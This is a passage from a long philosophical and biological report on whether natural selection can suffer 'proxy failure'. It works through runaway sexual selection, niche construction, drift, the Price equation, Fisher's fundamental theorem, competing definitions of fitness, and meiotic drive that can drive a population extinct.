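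Pernu describes proxy failure as the corruption of a signal that a controller relies on. Selection doesn't rely on a signal, so organisms have none to corrupt. This supports the conclusion that selection is exempt from proxy failure, but it requires rejecting Pernu's premise that selection is a controller.

### How competitors change the terms of competition

The other half of the claim is that selection stands outside the competition. In one sense this is trivial, since selection is not an organism and has no rivals. The claim is more interesting if it means that the criterion of success is independent of the organisms competing to meet it. This is true in the stabilising selection model, where the optimum stays fixed whatever the population does, but it is often false in nature.

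Whether it is better for a parent to have sons or daughters depends on what other parents are having. If a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young, males average eight offspring each and females two, because every young animal has one father and one mother. A parent that produces mostly sons will then have many more grandchildren than one that produces mostly daughters, and genes for producing sons will spread. As males become more common, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equally common, assuming that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

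Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and it need not settle at any value. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described three kinds of male side-blotched lizard in California. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take mates from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak into the large territories of orange males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which defeats the yellows. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so even in a constant physical environment the most successful type keeps changing, and there is no best throat colour for selection to move the lizards towards.

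Mate choice can even push a criterion further and further from where it started. R. A. Fisher described the process, which in peafowl would go roughly as follows.

1. Some hens happen to prefer cocks with slightly longer tails, perhaps because long tails once went with good health.
2. Long-tailed cocks get more matings, so genes for long tails spread.
3. Hens with the preference tend to mate with long-tailed cocks, so their chicks inherit genes for both. The sons display the tail and the daughters the preference.
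4. When long-tailed cocks succeed, they therefore also pass on genes for preferring long tails.
5. The average preference grows stronger, long tails bring even more matings, and the cycle repeats.

A hen that went against the trend and chose a short-tailed cock would have short-tailed sons, and few other hens would want them. John and colleagues compare her to Princeton University, which tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy.

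These steps do not always lead to runaway. A simplified version of Russell Lande's 1981 model shows when they do. Let *s* = *ap* − *ct* be the overall push of selection on tail length, where *p* is the hens' average preference, *t* is the cocks' average tail length, *a* is the strength of the mating advantage and *c* is how strongly longer tails reduce survival. In each generation, tails grow by *Gs* and the preference grows by *Bs*, where *G* is again the heritable variance (now of tail length) and *B* measures how strongly the genes for tail length and preference occur together. The push therefore changes by (*aB* − *cG*)*s* each generation.

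With *G* = 0.5, *B* = 0.2, *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.06, the push shrinks by 1% per generation and tails settle at some length. If long tails harm survival less, with *c* at only 0.02, the push grows by 1% per generation, doubling about every 70 generations. Real tails cannot keep growing like this, because longer tails will eventually reduce survival much more steeply than in the model. But where they stop depends partly on the hens' preference, which evolved together with the tails.

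Peafowl therefore help set the standard they compete under. Their own mating decisions make up a large part of it, and it evolves. Whether the result is a proxy failure is a separate question that depends on the hen's goal. A tail that no longer indicates vigour has failed as a proxy if her goal is vigorous offspring, but not if her goal is many grandchildren, because attractive sons are a good way of getting them.

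Organisms also change the physical conditions they live in. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1983 that biologists were wrong to treat the environment as a set of problems that organisms then solve. He put the point as a pair of equations. In the usual picture, how organisms change depends on both the organisms and the environment, but how the environment changes depends only on the environment. Lewontin thought that it depends on the organisms too. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this into a theory of *niche construction* in a 2003 book of that name, adding that offspring inherit the altered surroundings as well as genes.

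One of their examples is the earthworm. Its ancestors lived in water, and its kidney-like organs still suit an animal with water to spare. On land, earthworms burrow, drag in leaves and change the texture of the soil. This makes water easier to absorb, so they can live there without the rebuilt organs one might expect selection to have produced. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in each generation selection closed 5% of the gap between worm and optimum by changing the worms, and burrowing closed another 15% by changing the optimum. Three-quarters of the eventual fit would then come from changes to the soil. Selection would be like a thermostat whose setting could be lowered by a cold room.

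Niche construction can also push a trait further in the direction it is already going. John and colleagues' table of examples includes "runaway niche construction", in which the constructed niche is the regulator and the trait it selects is the agent. This resembles Fisher's process, in which tail and preference stay together because chicks inherit both, but here the trait and the conditions that favour it stay together because they are in the same place. If the table is right, organisms can build the regulator that selects their traits.

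Many biologists accept the examples but deny that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right. They say it is one of many influences on selection, like weather or predators, and that standard theory can already describe it. This disagreement matters less here than in biology, because both sides accept that organisms alter the conditions of their own success.

Pernu could still appeal to the principle that fitter variants tend to spread, which no competitor can alter. But competitors influence which variants are fitter. That influence alone does not mean that selection has failed, since failure requires a goal.

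### Other processes that move populations

Calling selection the most general controller also suggests that it is in charge of where populations go. Several other processes move them too.

The best known is genetic drift, which is change due to chance in who reproduces. Suppose a variant leaves 1.1 offspring on average, against 1.0 for its rivals. This 10% advantage is large by the standards of most evolution. If the variant starts as a single copy in a large population, and the number of offspring varies randomly in the simplest way (a Poisson distribution), it will still die out about 82% of the time, usually because its first few carriers are unlucky.

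Drift also disturbs stabilising selection. In Lynch's model for organisms with one set of chromosomes, the population average varies around its long-run value with a variance of (*ω*² + *P*)/2*N*, where *N* is the effective population size. With *ω*² = 9 and *P* = 1, the average is typically about 0.3 units from that value in a population of 50, and about 0.007 units from it in a population of 100,000. Selection therefore keeps bacteria much closer to an optimum than a small population of large animals, even if the optimum and the strength of selection are the same.

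Mutation can pull the average steadily to one side if it produces one kind of change more often than its opposite. This pull is far too weak to matter in the worked example, but it can matter a great deal for traits with diminishing returns, such as the speed of an enzyme that is already so fast that more speed would hardly help the cell. In Lynch's formula for such traits, selection weakens roughly exponentially as the trait improves, while the pull of mutation grows with the trait's distance from the average that mutation alone would produce. The trait can therefore stop well short of the best possible value. Lynch also finds that populations under identical conditions can sometimes form two clusters, one where selection mainly determines the trait and one where mutation does. An observer could easily mistake these clusters for adaptations to two different environments.

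Development restricts the options further, because some variants arise easily and others hardly ever. Adult centipedes, for example, almost always have an odd number of leg pairs. An even number would presumably work about as well, but the way their segments form makes it very rare, so selection has almost no even-numbered variants to act on. Genes that affect two traits at once also constrain selection. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a "flying-kite effect" in which selection pushes one trait after a moving optimum and drags a second trait away from its own, stationary optimum. The second trait stays displaced for as long as the first keeps moving.

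None of these cases is a proxy failure. A boiler can fail to heat a house on a cold night because it is too small, even if its thermometer is accurate. Similarly, when drift or mutation keeps a population away from an optimum, no organism has exploited the difference between a measure and a goal. But these cases do count against the idea that selection sits at the top of a hierarchy and directs everything below it.

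Jonathan Bartlett, who like Pernu commented on the article by John and colleagues, objected that it credited selection with too much. He thought selection only eliminates, so it can remove bad proxies and reward good ones that already exist, but can't create or repair one. He added that it can't favour something that will be useful later, because it depends on what works now. Wallace had written something similar to Darwin in 1866, when he complained that the phrase "natural selection" was a metaphor. He thought nature exterminates the worst variations more than it picks out special ones.

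Bartlett is right about where new variants come from but underestimates what elimination can do over time. Suppose a useful structure requires two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million births, in a population with a million births per generation. Both will occur together in one newborn about once in a million generations. If the first is useful on its own and spreads through the whole population, an animal with both will appear about once per generation. Selection produced neither mutation, but it made the combination arise about a million times more often. Bartlett's argument is stronger when the first mutation has no use of its own, because selection then can't help it spread.

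In their reply, John and colleagues conceded that they had given too little attention to drift and other forces, but maintained that selection is a hard constraint on proxy failure at lower levels. They added that processes such as runaway mate choice can shape evolution within that constraint, since they affect which variants are available for selection later. This seems a good answer to Bartlett, but it claims less than their description of selection as the regulator of all living creatures. A process that only rules out the worst options limits how a population evolves without determining what happens within those limits.

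### A cause, or a summary of causes?

This report has so far treated selection as a process that acts on populations, with varying success. Some philosophers of biology deny that it acts on them at all. When a hawk eats a pale mouse on dark soil, the hawk's eyesight and the mouse's colour explain the death. Every other birth and death in the population has its own such causes. Once these are all listed, it is not obvious that selection causes anything further.

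Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that natural selection is the statistical result of many individual lives, each with its own causes, and that nothing outside the competition controls it. Denis Walsh has defended a similar view. In the same way, a country's death rate is a real and useful number, but it doesn't cause any deaths. Matthen and Ariew also pointed out a difference between selection and physical forces. Two forces on a stone add up by a simple rule, but no general rule exists for adding an advantage in escaping hawks to an advantage in resisting disease. One has to work out how many offspring the animals will have, which is already the outcome that the "force" was supposed to explain.

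Elliott Sober gave the best-known version of the opposing view in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), which treats selection, mutation, migration and drift as forces that can act on a population together or separately. Roberta Millstein later argued that selection is a causal process at the level of the population. The hawk's meal counts as selection only because the mice differ in colour and this affects which get eaten. In a population of identical pale mice, the same hawk could eat the same mouse without any selection. The difference between the mice is a property of the group, and Millstein holds that such properties can be causes.

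Experiments give some support to this side. In 1957 Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky reported on 20 populations of fruit flies that began with the same mixture of two chromosome types. Ten started from about 4,000 flies and ten from only 20. After about a year and a half, the mixture varied much more among the populations with few founders. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber argued in 2005 that scientists normally identify causes in this way, by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. Here the experimenters changed the number of founders, which is a property of a population and not of any single fly. The experiment is more directly about drift than selection, but the argument also applies to selection, since breeders and biologists can change how strongly a trait affects reproduction and watch the population evolve faster or slower. Selection may be a cause in much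 the same way as the pressure of a gas, which can burst a balloon even though the gas consists entirely of molecules.

This makes the causal view seem more plausible. But a defender of the statistical view can reply that these experiments change the lives of many individuals, and that the population-level description is only a convenient way to summarize those changes.

If the statistical view is correct, selection can't suffer proxy failure, because a statistical summary has no goal. John and colleagues could then no longer treat selection literally as a regulator. Lineages would still evolve traits that later ruined them, but this wouldn't be a failure of selection.

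The causal view leaves the exemption claim open, because a process can have effects without having a goal, as a river does when it carves a valley. Sober illustrated selection with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes and several layers with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because size is what gets a ball through the holes. If someone used the toy to collect green balls and a few small red ones got in, the red ones would reach the bottom too, and size would have failed as a proxy for colour. The toy would be sorting the balls exactly as before, and the failure would exist only because someone wanted green ones.

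## Does natural selection have a goal it could miss?

Sober's toy sorts its balls badly only for someone who wants green ones. Likewise, natural selection can be said to fail only if it has a goal. That goal might be fitness, or it might be something longer-term, such as the survival of a lineage, with fitness as a proxy. Selection might also have no goal at all.

### When a new goal makes the failure disappear

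Peter Nonacs, a biologist who commented on the article by John and colleagues, thought that two of its examples of proxy failure came from naming the wrong goal. One was the peahen's runaway taste for long tails, which serves her well if her goal is grandchildren rather than healthy chicks. The other was the race among newborn marsupials to reach a teat. Strong arms help a newborn win a teat, but it gains nothing if growing them causes it to die before breeding, so selection should produce the best compromise between strong arms and later survival. Nonacs argued that the mother's goal is the same compromise.

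This works for the peahen but less well for the marsupial. Suppose that a strong-armed newborn takes the last teat and has a 50% chance of reaching adulthood, while the sibling it displaces would have had an 80% chance. The mother would do better with the sibling. But if the gene for strong arms is rare, the sibling has only a 50% chance of carrying it, so the chance that the sibling would reach adulthood with the gene is 40%, against 50% for the newborn. The gene can therefore spread even though it reduces the number of surviving offspring the mother can expect, and even if leaving descendants is the only goal that she and the newborn have.

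In their reply, John and colleagues accepted Nonacs's reading of the peahen, but not as the only correct one. They imagined a second island where runaway selection never starts, perhaps because a predator catches cocks with above-average tails. Birds there would waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness. Calling the first island's hens successful is accurate but omits this difference. Strong forearms may similarly have helped each marsupial newborn while preventing its descendants from evolving to live like whales or bats, which have no marsupial equivalents.

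That is a good reason to look at several levels. But if nothing limits the choice of goal, failure becomes too easy to find, because one could pick any outcome that natural selection hasn't produced and call it the goal.

John and colleagues' own account of teleonomy attributes a goal to a system only where doing so explains the system's behaviour simply. The biologist Gardner (2019), reviewing a book on agency in evolution, similarly held that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, and that the interesting question about agency is whether the concept helps biologists form testable hypotheses. By that standard, attributing a goal to natural selection should help biologists predict what selection does.

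### Actual and expected offspring

Fitness is the obvious candidate for such a goal, but biologists have used the word in different ways. Some have defined it as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation. This definition makes fitness easy to measure, but it risks emptying "the fittest survive" of content. The phrase would then mean only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring, which explains nothing and which no observation could contradict.

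The usual solution is to define fitness by expected offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat individual fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. On this view, known as the *propensity interpretation*, an organism's traits and environment give it a propensity to leave a certain number of offspring, and chance may then give it more or fewer. The claim that the fitter variant will probably leave more offspring is no longer empty, because the fitter variant sometimes leaves fewer.

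The new difficulty is measuring the propensity. Suppose biologists estimate from past counts that two variants' fitnesses are in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation the variants leave equal numbers of offspring. The estimate may be wrong, or the fitter variant may have been unlucky. Counting earlier generations doesn't fully settle this, because luck may have affected them too. Biologists need other evidence, such as a study of which variant's beak cracks the local seeds better.

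Variation in offspring number also matters, for instance when the environment changes from year to year, so a simple average does not always summarize the propensity correctly. Fitness may therefore have no single formula that suits every case.

If the goal is for variants with higher expected success to increase their share of the population, this definition leaves organisms no gap between proxy and goal to exploit. The number of offspring an individual actually leaves could serve as a noisy measure of its expected number, since the individual that leaves the most in any generation has usually been lucky as well as fit. But luck is not heritable, so a lineage can't evolve to exploit it. Any heritable way of leaving more offspring raises the expected number too. In this sense, Haig is right that fitness is not a proxy for anything else.

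Such a goal is very easy to meet, because selection achieves it almost by arithmetic, whatever happens to the organisms. People who call fitness the goal of selection often mean the more ambitious claim that selection makes organisms fitter.

### The Price equation

To check this, it helps to separate what selection does to a population from everything else that changes it. The geneticist George Price published an equation for this in 1970. Give each parent a number *p* for some trait, let *w* be the number of its offspring, and let *d* be the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. If *W* is the average of *w*, then

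change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*

The first term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *p*), describes selection. It is the average of the product *wp* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *p*. It is positive if parents with high values of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference.

The second term describes transmission. E means the average over all parents, and multiplying *d* by *w* gives more weight to parents with more offspring. This term is zero if offspring resemble their parents on average. Mutation or a change in living conditions can make it positive or negative.

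Dividing by *W* turns both terms into amounts per offspring.

In a population of four self-fertilising plants, two are 20 cm tall and leave three offspring each, and two are 10 cm tall and leave one each. The average height is 15 cm and *W* is 2. The covariance is 35 − 30 = 5, so selection adds 5/2 = 2.5 cm. If the soil has become poorer and every offspring grows 1 cm shorter than its parent, transmission subtracts 1 cm and the new average is 16.5 cm.

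The equation is always true because it follows from the definitions of its terms. It holds whether the trait is harmful or useful, and even if *p* is an arbitrary number with no biological meaning. This makes it very useful for bookkeeping, but none of its terms is a target. To find out whether selection raises fitness, one enters fitness itself as the trait.

### A population that gets less fit

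Suppose every animal in a large population would have one offspring if left alone. Some are cooperators, who give up one unit of fitness to give a random partner three. The others, defectors, give nothing. Offspring copy their parents' behavior.

If *x* is the share of cooperators, every animal receives 3*x* on average from others. A defector therefore has fitness 1 + 3*x*, while a cooperator, who gives up one unit, has fitness 3*x*. A defector has one more offspring than a cooperator whatever the mix, so selection favours defectors in every generation. But the population's mean fitness is 1 + 2*x*, which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

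The change is slow at first. If 1% of the animals are defectors at the start, 83% still cooperate after ten generations. After 14 generations only 52% do, and after 19 about 0.5%. By then the population, which had been nearly tripling every generation, barely replaces itself.

With cooperators and defectors equally common, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring, defectors 2.5, and the mean is 2. In the next generation cooperators make up 37.5%, and mean fitness is 1.75. The Price equation, with fitness as the trait, splits this fall of 0.25 into two parts:

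- The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which here is 0.25. Dividing by the mean of 2 gives a rise of 0.125, because the fitter animals left more offspring.
- The transmission term is a fall of 0.375. The share of cooperators has dropped by 0.125, and each of them gave away three units, so every animal now receives 0.375 less.

In this example the fall is three times the rise whatever the mix.

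This result depends on partners being random. Cooperation could spread if cooperators mostly helped relatives, who tend to carry the same gene. With these numbers, it spreads if a cooperator's probability of having a cooperative partner exceeds a defector's by more than 1/3, because the extra help outweighs the cost. Mean fitness would then rise.

In John and colleagues' terms, one could call the random-partner version a closed proxy failure, with natural selection as the regulator, an animal's fitness relative to its rivals as the proxy, and high mean fitness as the goal. But the example equally suggests that mean fitness was never the goal. Someone who expected selection to raise it would predict that cooperators spread, but they don't spread in any generation.

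The example also shows that the goal John and colleagues assign to selection, transmitting genetic material, is ambiguous. If the goal is to transmit a larger *amount* of it, selection moves away from the goal here. If the goal is a larger *share* for whichever variants are fitter, selection achieves it, but selection could never fail to achieve a goal defined that way.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

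For decades many biologists believed that a theorem ruled out such cases. In 1930 R. A. Fisher stated that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from genes whose effects add up. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, but he also constructed an example in which the mean fitness of an evolving population falls.

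In 1972 Price offered an interpretation that reconciles the two. He took the theorem to describe only part of the change in mean fitness between one generation and the next. This part is the change that would have occurred if gene variants had become more or less common as they did, but each had kept its earlier average effect on fitness. For populations with separate generations, it equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness.

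In the example above, that is 0.25/2, or 0.125. Fisher's theorem therefore holds exactly in a population whose mean fitness is falling. It doesn't describe the fall of 0.375 or imply that fitness reaches a maximum.

Researchers still disagree about what the theorem's quantity means. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends it as the change due to natural selection and argues that Fisher badly explained a simple and robust intuition. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), sides with the sceptics because selection also changes the average effects that the theorem holds fixed. The cooperation example supports Birch. Animals receive less help because defectors have outbred cooperators, so selection caused the fall in fitness as well as the rise.

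The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested, as a compromise, that the theorem gives the effect of selection in a constant environment. "Environment" must then include the mix of genes in the population. Birch replies that selection changes that mix simply by acting, so selection in a constant environment is impossible whenever the mix affects fitness. Birch does see value in a more modest reading by the mathematician Warren Ewens, which is that Fisher's part of the change in mean fitness, unlike the total change, can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom. This is a real mathematical insight, but it doesn't imply that selection tends to increase fitness.

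### Does selection maximise anything?

Birch's review distinguishes four claims that biologists conflate when they say that selection maximises fitness. One is that evolution stops only when a population's mean fitness is at its highest, and another is that selection always increases mean fitness until then. The other two are the equivalent claims about individuals, that evolution stops only when every organism has the best available trait, and that it always moves towards that state.

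The claims about mean fitness go back to Sewall Wright's 1932 picture of populations climbing hills in a landscape where height is mean fitness. Mean fitness does rise reliably in models where only one gene affects fitness, mating is random, the gene's variants differ only in survival, and their fitness doesn't depend on how common they are. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, the result no longer holds in general.

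In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness declines and evolution stops far from any peak in fitness. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. A gene may help a parent because of the other genes the parent carries, then harm offspring that inherit it without them. When a variant's fitness depends on how common it is, a population can even settle where mean fitness is at a minimum.

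The claims about individuals hold up better. In a population of defectors, each defector leaves one offspring, while a lone cooperator would leave none unless another animal helped it. Every animal is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*, even though the population has the lowest mean fitness in the model. Ecologists who ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its own fitness would correctly predict defection.

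But the claims about individuals also have exceptions. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are the fittest. Those with no copy are vulnerable to malaria, and those with two have sickle-cell anaemia. Even if everyone in a population had exactly one copy, about a quarter of the next generation would have none and another quarter would have two. Selection can keep both gene variants common but can't give everybody the fittest combination.

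Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" treats such states as temporary stops. A later mutation might, for example, give all its carriers malaria resistance without anaemia, and the population would then move on. Birch accepts that this can happen, but a theory of selection alone can't guarantee it, because it depends on which mutations arise and on whether the environment stays the same for long enough.

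Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project is the most sustained recent attempt to link gene frequencies with optimal behaviour. It shows that if all individuals behave optimally, no trait in the specified set of options could gain an advantage. Birch objects that this state need not be stable. A population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene meets the condition, but in the next generation some inherit no copies and others inherit two. Birch concludes that biologists should look for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then check whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

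So there is no known quantity that selection always increases and that could also count as a substantial goal. Even if there were one, it wouldn't prove that selection has a goal, since a marble in a bowl always ends up at the lowest point without aiming for it. But it would be the best available evidence for the ambitious version of "fitness is the goal".

### Fitness as a stand-in for persistence

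Perhaps fitness is only a means to some further end. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise none of them, so a biologist who counts hatchlings will overestimate its fitness. Counting fledglings is better, and counting grandchildren is better still, but it isn't obvious which generation to stop at.

In 2013, Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a definition of fitness that sets no limit on the number of generations counted. It considers every possible line of descent from an organism and averages their growth rates, weighted by probability, as the number of generations increases without limit. For example, an asexual organism that always leaves exactly one offspring and another that leaves either none or two, with equal probability, both leave one on average, so they are equally fit by expected number of offspring. But if the offspring inherit these habits, the second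 organism's line has an 86% chance of having died out after ten generations, and a 98% chance after a hundred. Under Pence and Ramsey's definition, the first organism is fitter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if fitness is defined with no time limit, an organism has zero fitness when all its possible lines of descent eventually die out. If all life on Earth must end one day, every organism has the same fitness, and differences in fitness can't explain why one variant replaces another. In practice, one has to stop counting descendants at some point, and the choice of when can change which variant is fitter.

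Other proposals drop reproduction as the basic measure of fitness. Leigh Van Valen wanted a theory that would cover whole communities of species, which don't have offspring in the usual way, and proposed that the fitter community is the one that controls more energy. Frédéric Bouchard argues that evolution by natural selection maximises the persistence of lineages. In his view, the fitter lineage is the one with the greater propensity to last for some chosen period, and high reproduction is one very effective way to last. An advantage of this measure is that it applies to cases such as termites and the fungus they farm, which adapt together but do not reproduce as one organism.

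If persistence is the goal of natural selection and reproductive success is the measure, proxy failure is possible. The grazing animals that outbred their rivals and then starved would be an example. But if "fitness" simply means persistence, as Bouchard proposes, the measure and the goal are again the same. The possibility of failure therefore depends on treating persistence as a goal separate from the reproduction that selection acts on.

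This is the weakest point in the case for persistence as a goal. Treating persistence rather than reproduction as the goal changes the prediction only when the two favour different variants. When that happens within a population, the variant that reproduces faster usually spreads, as the greedy grazers did, so persistence usually predicts the wrong winner.

Selection also takes place among lineages, and the lineages alive today are those that lasted. This may explain why some kinds of organism are common. But selection among lineages doesn't make persistence the goal of selection among the individuals inside them.

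### Organisms as agents and evolution as an agent

People often talk about evolution as if it were an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes the familiar picture of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Veit was reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the book that Gardner criticised, in which Okasha distinguishes two ways of thinking. Biologists may treat an *evolved organism* as an agent, as when they say that a bird stores seeds in order to survive the winter, or they may treat *evolution itself* as an agent that picks one variant over another.

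Okasha is much more sympathetic to the first habit. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks it works when applied to something with "unity of purpose". An organism usually has this, because its parts contribute to the single overall goal of enhancing its fitness. A bird's eyes, wings and memory all help it find the seeds. Genes and groups have this unity less often, since a group's members may each do better at the others' expense.

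Treating evolution as an agent is harder to justify. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha argues that populations climb the hills in Wright's landscape only under particular conditions, and even then they don't usually take the steepest route. Likening selection to goal-directed choice is therefore misleading.

In the cooperation example, we correctly predict defection if we imagine each animal trying to leave as many offspring as it can. Imagining that evolution is trying to make the population as fit as possible leads us to predict cooperation, which is wrong. By Gardner's standard of usefulness, then, we should treat organisms as agents here, but not evolution. This distinction also explains how a peahen or an embryo can have a goal, in the teleonomic sense, even if the process that produced it has none.

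### Selection of and selection for

Biologists say there was selection *for* a trait when the trait helped organisms survive and reproduce, though the phrase can sound as if selection had a purpose. Sober used the sorting toy to distinguish selection *of* green balls from selection *for* smallness. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) applies the same distinction to hearts, which pump blood and also make thumping noises. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both traits spread, so there has been selection *of* both. But there was selection *for* pumping only, because only pumping helped the animals survive and reproduce.

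The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). As Sober reconstructs their argument, saying that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping implies that pumping would have spread even without thumping. Something must make that true, either a mind that prefers pumping or laws about which traits selection favours. But selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that no such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. They concluded that selection can't distinguish between traits that always occur together.

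Fodor had made a similar argument before. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, responded to a version in which Fodor concluded that natural selection can't explain which traits populations have.

Sober's main answer is that "selection for" describes a cause and needs no mind. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. To test whether there is selection for the heart's pumping or for its noise, one could muffle the noise while letting the heart pump, then stop the pumping while keeping the noise. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

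Dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out laws either. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the position of every other body, yet it follows a law. Evolutionary theory also has lawlike generalisations, such as the sex-ratio rule that selection favours parents who produce the rarer sex.

In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said that critics had misread them. They agreed that one trait may cause fitness while its companion does not, and that scientists can discover which. Their complaint was that the *theory* of natural selection doesn't draw the distinction, so biologists have to study the natural history of each case. When humans breed animals, by contrast, one can ask the breeder which trait they were selecting for. This complaint about the theory is much weaker than the claim Sober attacked. Biologists do need to study hearts to learn what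 hearts do, but that isn't a defect in the theory of selection, just as the need to measure a planet's mass isn't a defect in the theory of gravity.

A mutant heart that thumped but didn't pump would fool an inspector who tested hearts by listening for thumps. But the mutation couldn't spread by natural selection, because the animal would die. Thumping was never selection's proxy for pumping, even when the two always went together. A trait that happens to accompany a useful one can spread with it, but only while the two occur together.

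This supports the exemption claim, but only for traits and their effects on reproduction, and it doesn't give selection a purpose. Pumping spread because of what it did for animals with hearts, and the process would just as readily have spread a trait that left the whole population worse off.

### Where a goal would have to come from

According to one popular theory of biological function, a trait's function is whatever it was selected for, so a trait can have a purpose that nobody intended. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is what they are supposed to do, and a heart that stops has failed. Likewise, if mothers' hormone tests spread because they screened out poor embryos, that screening would be their goal under this theory.

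Christie, Brusse and colleagues show in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* that the theory is limited by its assumption that a trait's benefit also explains why the trait evolved. This is often false when selection changes the conditions it operates under. In side-blotched lizards, for example, saying that orange males exist because they can defeat blue males leaves out the yellow males, which stop orange males from taking over.

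Even without such complications, the theory gives natural selection itself no function. Hearts descend from earlier hearts, some of which did better than others, but natural selection is not a trait that organisms inherited because ancestral versions of it outbred their rivals. Nor did anyone design it, as engineers designed the governor, or state its purpose, as the officials in Hanoi did for their bounty.

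The view that selection has no goal therefore has the best support of the three. Calling fitness its goal in the undemanding sense is harmless, but adds nothing to the statement that fitter variants tend to spread. The more ambitious goals, such as mean fitness or persistence, would allow proxy failure but predict selection's behaviour badly. If selection has no goal, it can't suffer proxy failure. John and colleagues could still assign it a goal to compare populations, as they did with the two islands of peafowl. The failures they found would then be real differences between populations, measured against a standard they had chosen.

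## Can selection ruin the populations it acts on?

People who say natural selection has a goal often mean the survival of genes, populations or species. If that is the goal, selection would fail most clearly by favouring a variant that wipes out the population it spreads through. Biologists have worked out several ways this could happen and have observed some of them in the laboratory.

Most of these cases involve more than one *level of selection*, the kind of unit being selected. Genes in the same body can compete to get into its sperm or eggs. Cells can compete within a body, organisms within a population, and groups or species with one another. A variant can succeed at one level and fail at another, as a cancer cell does when it outgrows its neighbours and kills the patient.

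### Genes that take more than half

Animals usually carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. *Meiosis*, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, normally puts each copy into half of them. In *meiotic drive*, one copy gets into more than half, often because it kills or disables the sperm that lack it.

Suppose that embryos with two copies of a driver die. Animals with one copy are healthy and, whichever sex they are, pass the driver on with probability *k*, which would be 0.5 under fair inheritance. Let *q* be the driver's frequency among the sperm and eggs that form a generation. If these meet at random, *q*² of the embryos receive two copies, 2*q*(1 − *q*) receive one, and (1 − *q*)² receive none. The survivors make up 1 − *q*² of all embryos. Only the single-copy survivors can pass on the driver, so its next frequency is

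2*kq*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*²) = 2*kq*/(1 + *q*)

The frequency stops changing when 1 + *q* = 2*k*, so the driver settles at *q* = 2*k* − 1.

Under fair inheritance that value is zero, and selection removes the gene. But if *k* = 0.9, the driver climbs from 1% to about 66% in ten generations and settles at 80%. At that level 64% of embryos receive two copies, so survival has fallen from 100% to 36%. A couple that once needed two embryos to replace itself now needs between five and six. A species that produces thousands of eggs could easily withstand this, but one that raises four young in a lifetime would die out.

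When the driver makes up 80% of gene copies, selection at the two levels cancels out. The deaths of individuals with two copies cut its share to 44%, and drive in the survivors brings it back to 80%.

The *t*-haplotype, a block of linked genes in house mice, resembles this driver in that many versions of it kill embryos that inherit two copies, but it drives only in males. By the same reasoning, with *k* = 0.9 in males and fair inheritance in females, the driver ends up in 60% of sperm and a third of eggs. That kills 20% of embryos, compared with 64% when it drives in both sexes.

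### A driver that uses up one sex

A driver on a sex chromosome can do more damage. In flies and mammals, sperm with an X chromosome produce daughters and sperm with a Y produce sons. If a Y chromosome disables all the X-bearing sperm, its carrier has only sons, and every son inherits the driving Y. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that such a chromosome can drive a population to extinction.

Suppose a population starts with 1,000 females and 1,000 males, and one of the males carries the driver. Every female mates with a random male and has four offspring. An ordinary male has two sons per mate and a driving male has four, so the ratio of driving to ordinary males doubles every generation.

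| Generation | Males with the driver | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 31,000 |
| 10 | 51% | 422,000 |
| 12 | 80% | 273,000 |
| 14 | 94% | 23,000 |
| 16 | 98% | 158 |
| 17 | 99% | 5 |

The population appears to thrive for the first ten generations, but in generation 18 no females remain. The driver outbreeds its rival two to one until the end.

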